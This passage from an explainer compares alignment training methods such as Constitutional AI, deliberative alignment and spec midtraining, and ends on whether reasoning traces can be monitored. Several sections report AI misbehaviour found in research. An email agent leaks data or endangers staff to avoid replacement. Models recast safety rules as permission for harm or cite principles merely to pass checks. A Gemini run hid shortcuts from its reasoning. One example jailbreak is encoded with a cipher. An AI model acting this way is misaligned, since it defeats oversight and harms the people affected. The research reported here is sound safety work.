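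score = (1 − v) × (0.3 + 0.7b)

Here v is 1 if the answer breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, and b is the share of the other relevant rules that it follows. A safe answer that follows half of them scores 0.65, and an unsafe one scores zero.

All the models had the rules in their prompts. Fifteen rounds of Self-Refine raised Qwen3-14B's average from 51.0 to 58.0 percent but used about 40 times as many tokens. Self-Refine lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 44.5 to 35.2 percent, probably because the model was too weak to revise its own work well. Switching on Qwen's built-in reasoning, without separate critiques or revisions, raised its average to 57.3 percent and used less than twice the original number of tokens. For a model that can already reason before it answers, a long external loop may use far more tokens to get about the same improvement.

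Some training also takes little enough compute to repeat when principles change. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used synthetic documents to train small add-ons that make a model follow a constitution. A developer can attach one to an existing model and adjust its strength, trading resistance to attacks against willingness to help with harmless requests. The add-ons resisted jailbreaks better than prompting did, particularly in long contexts and in attacks spread over several turns. Prompting is only the first step of a method like Reflect, so a full loop of critique and revision might have done better. But rereading the whole conversation for each critique takes the most compute when conversations are long.

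Rare but serious errors can justify the loop even for a well-trained model, as long as the loop's check doesn't flag too many good answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the check catches 90 percent of harmful answers but also flags 5 percent of good ones. It would send about 51 of every 1,000 answers for revision, and only about one of those would need it. Bell and colleagues found that their models tended to report violations that GPT-4.1 did not. A developer could save computation by running the loop only on sensitive topics, such as medication doses, but the revision step would still have to leave good answers mostly unchanged.

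The two uses can also be combined, since a developer can later train on the revisions that the loop produces for users. But Bell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on such revisions could do worse inside the loop than ordinary models. They suspected that the fine-tuned models had learned to name the principles, so that their answers looked compliant and passed the check without following the principles. A developer who trains on the revisions and keeps the loop running should therefore retest the check on the new model's answers.

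## Training the model to write its reasoning out

Prompting a model to critique and revise its answers is limited by how well the model can already do both. A developer can instead keep written reasoning in the training examples, to train the model to reason about the rules before it answers. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, left the critiques out of their training examples.

### Deliberative alignment, step by step

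The best-known method that keeps the reasoning is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and used for its o-series of reasoning models. The written rules, called safety specifications, take the place of a constitution. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes roughly these steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model a prompt from a known safety category, with the rules for that category in the system prompt. The model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the rules, then an answer.
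3. Score the results with a reward model that has access to the rules, and discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the rules and fine-tune the model on the prompt, the trace and the answer.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

For the question about the neighbour's wifi, the system prompt in step 2 might contain rules about hacking. In its trace, the model might write that the user wants access without permission, and that the rules forbid giving instructions but allow safer suggestions. It would then advise the user to ask the neighbour for a guest password. The training record would include the question, the trace and the answer, but not the rules.

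This trace is about the user's request, so it makes sense without a first draft. The strongest reason for dropping the critiques in Constitutional AI was probably that they came attached to harmful drafts, and that reason doesn't apply here.

Call the prompt x, the rules s, the trace z and the answer y. The model that writes the data has s in its context, but the loss for the new model is

L(θ) = −log p_θ(z | x) − log p_θ(y | x, z)

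The rules appear in neither term, so the new model has to predict, from the prompt alone, a trace that another model wrote with access to the rules. To predict a passage that cites a rule, it has to learn what the rule says. If OpenAI had dropped the traces too, the loss would have been −log p_θ(y | x), as in the first stage of Constitutional AI.

A sample from o1, the first model in the series, shows what the traces are like. A user asks how to pay for a pornographic website without police being able to trace the payment. The user encodes the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In the trace, o1 decodes the message, works out that the user is trying to trick it, and goes through the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses in one line, without explanation.

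If OpenAI trained on a record like this without the trace, the model would learn only a flat refusal. Removing the critique from the wifi example in Constitutional AI loses much less, because the revision repeats the critique's reasons. Reasoning traces are therefore more valuable for training when the answers are short refusals than when the answers include reasons.

### The dispute over how new it was

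Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, emphasized how similar deliberative alignment is to Constitutional AI. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, Scott Alexander similarly called it a neat but straightforward extension of existing technology. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who worked on deliberative alignment, called the two methods fundamentally different and compared them to fast and slow thinking. He argued that in Constitutional AI, the model that answers users learns from better and worse responses, but doesn't learn the text of the constitution or how to reason about it in a particular case. He considered such reasoning crucial in unfamiliar situations, such as when a user writes in another language or in code to a model trained only in English.

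OpenAI likewise argues that Constitutional AI uses its rules only to generate training labels, so knowledge of the rules "is thereby lost to the model".

The two methods are similar because both are forms of context distillation, and both then use an AI judge that can read the rules to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Barak's description also fits the second stage of Constitutional AI better than the first. In the first stage, SL-CAI learns to imitate whole revisions, which often state the reasons behind a principle, so it does gain some knowledge of the rules.

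But Barak is right that SL-CAI is never trained to apply a rule to a case, and the coded request shows why that could matter. A model that answers directly has to recognise an encoded request as harmful while producing the first word of its reply, whereas o1 can decode the message in its reasoning trace and then judge it. Part of that advantage comes from working through the request before answering, and a reasoning model would have that part even if its training had never mentioned the rules.

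OpenAI's published results don't separate these effects. The company tested how well models resisted jailbreaks and answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, and found that o1 offered a better combination of the two than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But none of the other three models wrote a reasoning trace before answering, and all four differed in size and training data. A better test would compare two copies of the same reasoning model, one fine-tuned on answers with their reasoning traces and the other on those answers alone. Alexander also pointed out that o1 scored only about 95 percent on one of OpenAI's tests, which he considered an easy version of the problem.

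In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the method works well for teaching a model a company's content policy, but said he would be frightened if it were the main way of making AI safe. The model trains on its own reasoning, a model judges the results, and humans evaluate them only after the training loop has finished. He argued that if the model starts with a mistaken idea of what the rules are for, this process will entrench and spread the mistake. He also noted that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without this training, so attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at the reasoning trace.

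The first part of his objection also applies to Constitutional AI, where models write the revisions and compare the answers. Keeping the traces adds to the risk, because the model also learns any bad arguments that the filter in step 3 misses.

### Traces compared with documents about the rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to a fair comparison. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant follows a written specification, with reasoning traces in one version and without them in another. The version with traces follows the supervised part of deliberative alignment. They also tested a third way of teaching the reasons, which they call midtraining, where the model trains on synthetic documents about the specification and the reasons for its contents before fine-tuning.

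In a toy experiment, two copies of a small Llama model were trained on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The same thing could happen with refusals that give no reasons, since the model has to infer which reason the developer had in mind.

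In the more serious test, the model acts as a company's email agent and discovers that it may soon be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only simple chats with a single question and answer, and nothing similar to this scenario. The table gives the average share of trials in which the model acted harmfully.

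| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Reasoning traces helped the newer model a great deal and the older one much less. Training on documents and then conversations worked better for both models, even when the conversations had no traces, so a model can learn to act on the reasons for a rule without imitating written reasoning. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result.

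The researchers varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Qwen3-32B needed only about a tenth as many conversations to reach similar results if it was trained on the documents first and the conversations included traces. Without traces, it needed about a sixtieth as many. The larger saving without traces suggests that documents and traces partly teach the same thing. With enough conversations, the Qwen3 model trained on traces alone caught up, and both versions misbehaved too rarely for the test to show a difference.

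The documents also had an advantage in this test, because their specification was about self-preservation. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The conversations followed the same specification, but a chat about a user's problem would rarely explain it so fully.

The experiments also showed a risk in teaching models to reason about rules. Some models trained on a specification that contained only rules learned to reinterpret their own safety policies as permission for a harmful action. This happened in 20 percent of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6 percent for Qwen3. When the specification also explained the values behind each rule, the rates fell to 2 percent and zero. A specification of the same length that added more detailed rules instead reduced them only to 12 and 2 percent. All these models were trained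 on conversations with traces, so a trace that cites a rule doesn't guarantee that the model is following it.

Documents may have less effect after heavier training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers added documents about aligned or misaligned AI to the training of a model the size of o4-mini, then put it through something like the company's normal later training. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to the ones they described. In ordinary chats, both kinds of document led to similar results, slightly better than with no documents. In agentic tests, the documents made no measurable difference, because further reinforcement learning had a larger effect. Li, Wichers and colleagues used a much lighter stage of supervised fine-tuning after their documents, and they acknowledge that their method might not keep its advantage when a developer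 trains the model extensively to reason.

### Draft, critique and revision in one output

Deliberative alignment trains a model to think about a request before it answers. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) keeps the sequence Anthropic used in 2022. The model writes a draft, considers which principles it could follow better, and decides whether to revise. If it decides to revise, it adds a critique and a revision in the same output. Tags separate the parts, so a developer can show the user only the final answer. The principles stay in the context, and the developer can change them at any time.

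Bell and colleagues first taught the model this format by supervised fine-tuning. They discarded some examples so that two-thirds of the rest included a revision, because they wanted the model to regularly attempt revisions. In the second phase, the model wrote several outputs for each prompt, and each output received a reward with six parts.

| Part of the reward | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
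| Format | 0 to 1 | Whether the tags are valid and match the decision |
| Draft | −1, 0 or 1 | Whether the draft beats an answer from the untrained model |
| Revision | −λ to 1 | Whether the revision beats the draft; 0 if there is none |
| Both | 0 or 2 | Whether the draft and the revision both won |
| Rank | −1 to 1 | How the final answer compares with the others in its group |
| Length | −1 to 0 | How far the output runs over 512 tokens |

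Each part has its own weight, and λ limits the penalty for a revision that makes the draft worse. Suppose all the weights are 1, and consider only the three parts about drafts and revisions. A model that writes a poor draft and then fixes it earns −1 + 1 = 0, so it gains nothing by writing poor drafts on purpose. It earns 1 for a good draft that it leaves alone, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for a good draft that it improves.

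The large bonus for improving a good draft may explain why the trained models revised more than 90 percent of their drafts. The test prompts were fairly provocative, so many of the drafts probably needed revision. But a developer who wants a model to leave good answers alone would probably need to change this reward.

To compare the method with Constitutional AI, Bell and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B, with each method separately. Their replication of Constitutional AI included critique and revision as well as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which version's answers better followed principles that neither had trained on. The table shows how often Claude preferred the version that writes its critiques out.

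| Principles | Constitutional AI model also had the principles in its prompt | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| General | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Financial | 59.0% | 78.8% |
| Medical | 72.4% | 76.9% |

The smallest lead is probably the most informative. Without the principles in its prompt, the Constitutional AI model had no information about them, so it was bound to do badly on unusual ones. When the prompt included the financial principles, the model closed more than half of the gap.

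These results don't show what Constitutional AI loses by dropping the critique, because the winning model was also trained on GPT-4.1's text and on varied sets of principles. It was rewarded for how well it followed whichever principles were in the context, which is the skill the test measured.

A cleaner experiment would train one model on the same GPT-4.1 transcripts and another on a copy with everything before the final answer deleted. Both models would learn the same final answers under the same principles, but only the first would learn to write drafts and critiques. If both then went through the same reinforcement learning, with a judge that read only their final answers, any difference between them would come from the written reasoning. Bell and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

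The trained models did learn more than a format. The judge preferred a trained model's revision to that of its untrained counterpart, which was prompted to run the loop, in 55.0 to 82.9 percent of cases. The two Olmo models had the smallest leads, which could be due to chance. Human raters also preferred the trained models, but less often than Claude did. They chose them 85.3 percent of the time in comparisons where Claude chose them 91.3 percent of the time.

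The training also changed how models refused. Before training, about 18 percent of refusals gave no explanation or alternative, compared with 7.5 percent afterward. The share that suggested an alternative rose from 66 to 91 percent. Practice in writing critiques therefore seems to have put more reasons into the answers, much as Bai and colleagues wanted. It did not make the models harder to attack, since the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests, with no principles in the context, was 7.5 percent both before and after training.

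The trained models used about 2,148 tokens per prompt on average, counting both what they read and what they wrote, compared with 961 for the untrained model with the principles in its prompt. Running the loop by prompting used 3,487, so training reduced the total by about 38%. Most of that saving was in text the model reads. The trained models wrote over 1.7 times as many tokens as the prompted ones, and generating tokens usually costs more than reading them, so the trained version could still be more expensive.

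### Full traces or final answers only

*NaturalThoughts* compares the two training targets more directly, using science questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The first learned the full reasoning trace and the answer. The second learned only the answer that DeepSeek-R1 gave after its reasoning, which makes it the closest counterpart to SL-CAI. The third was the mixed version described earlier, with traces only for hard questions. The table shows accuracy on 198 difficult science questions and average response length in tokens.

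| Training target | Told to answer directly | Made to reason at length |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 34.0% (321) | Not tested |
| Full traces | 36.3% (5,134) | 37.6% (8,741) |
| Traces for hard questions only | 34.5% (799) | 38.9% (7,562) |

The original model scored 29.0 percent. Training it on full traces raised the score by 8.6 points, and training it on final answers alone raised it by 5.0 points, nearly three-fifths as much. When reasoning at length, the full-trace model wrote 27 times as much as the answer-only model.

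Models trained on only one kind of response kept producing it even when instructed otherwise. When instructed to think carefully, the model trained only on answers slipped to 32.4 percent accuracy. The model trained on full traces still wrote more than 5,000 tokens when instructed to answer directly. Training on a mixture avoided both problems and gave the best accuracy, even though only 36 percent of the examples included traces.

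Reasoning traces matter more for some tasks, such as operating websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a small model that learned this task from a larger model's recorded sessions. It completed 41.5 percent of test tasks after training on sessions with full reasoning, and 33.6 percent when the reasoning was removed. Cutting each passage of reasoning short was worse than removing it, with 31.0 percent completed when passages were cut off at 500 characters and 26.8 percent at 250. The paper suggests that the model learned to stop reasoning partway through.

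A model trained on the 2022 critiques and revisions, with the harmful drafts deleted, might do worse than one trained on the revisions alone, because a critique without its draft is only a fragment of reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The results for safety data are mixed. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tests removing the reasoning traces from refusals while keeping them in answers to harmless questions. The effect differed between models. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average on the safety tests changed only from 29.6 to 27.0 percent, but the general reasoning score fell from 44.0 to 42.0 percent. The paper suggests that switching between thinking and not thinking may have disrupted the model's reasoning, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

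A developer may also want to use pairs of prompts and revisions to fine-tune a model that already writes reasoning traces, a case Bai and colleagues did not have to consider in 2022. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines how this kind of fine-tuning can stop a model from writing out its reasoning. If each example has an empty space where the trace should be, and the loss covers that space, training rewards the model for leaving it empty. One remedy is to exclude the empty space from the loss, so that the model still learns the answer but isn't rewarded for skipping its reasoning.

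### Whether trained traces can be trusted

Many developers also want traces so they can check what a model is doing. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads the trace for signs of bad behaviour. Training the model to write particular traces might make them less useful for monitoring.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithful traces from monitorable ones. A trace is faithful if it reflects what shaped the answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect a particular behaviour. Suppose a model refuses every request that contains the word "steal", but its traces always discuss harm to shopkeepers. The traces are unfaithful, but a monitor could still use them to predict the refusals.

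Even imperfect traces can reveal things that answers don't. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a prompt contained a hint, models acknowledged it more often in their traces than in their answers. A reader who relies only on the reasons in a revised answer may therefore miss the influence that mattered most.

Supervised training on traces can make them easier to read. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it written examples to imitate, and its traces mixed languages and were hard to follow. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* presents this as an example of what can happen when training rewards only the final result. Starting with readable examples, as deliberative alignment does, gives the model a style that people can follow, at least until later training changes it.

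Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning is more dangerous. Google described an accidental case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

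A penalty like this makes any trace that mentions a shortcut less likely, and the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Supervised training on traces instead teaches the model to reproduce a trace together with the answer that followed it, and doesn't reward it for hiding something it was going to do anyway. Google's result is therefore evidence against punishing traces, but not much evidence about the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

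A model trained by imitation might also learn to recite the rules before every answer while deciding on other grounds. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research in which models often settled on an answer early and wrote the rest of the trace for show. Imitation is also usually combined with other training. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the second phase scores the draft directly, while the critique affects the score through the revision. Training therefore rewards whatever critique leads to a winning revision, whether or not the critique is candid.

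Many developers also train models to write shorter traces to save computation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that this usually makes traces less faithful, but that monitors can still detect most of what they could before. Some methods shortened traces by 40 to 65 percent without making them less faithful. A length penalty like the one Bell and colleagues used doesn't necessarily make a trace useless as a record of the model's reasoning, but a developer would have to test the particular method.

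Training can also aim to improve monitoring. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for a high mutual information between the trace z and the answer y:

I(z; y) = H(y) − H(y | z)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the trace, and H(y | z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If a reader of the trace can predict the outcome with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so reading it has removed about 0.53 bits.

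Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose traces had been deliberately made less informative, and it restored most or all of what monitors had lost. It also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models whose traces were intact. High mutual information does not guarantee a good explanation, since a trace containing only "I will refuse" would score very well, but they found that the gains came with more faithful reasoning. They suggest adding a separate stage of training for monitorability while protecting traces from direct pressure at other times.
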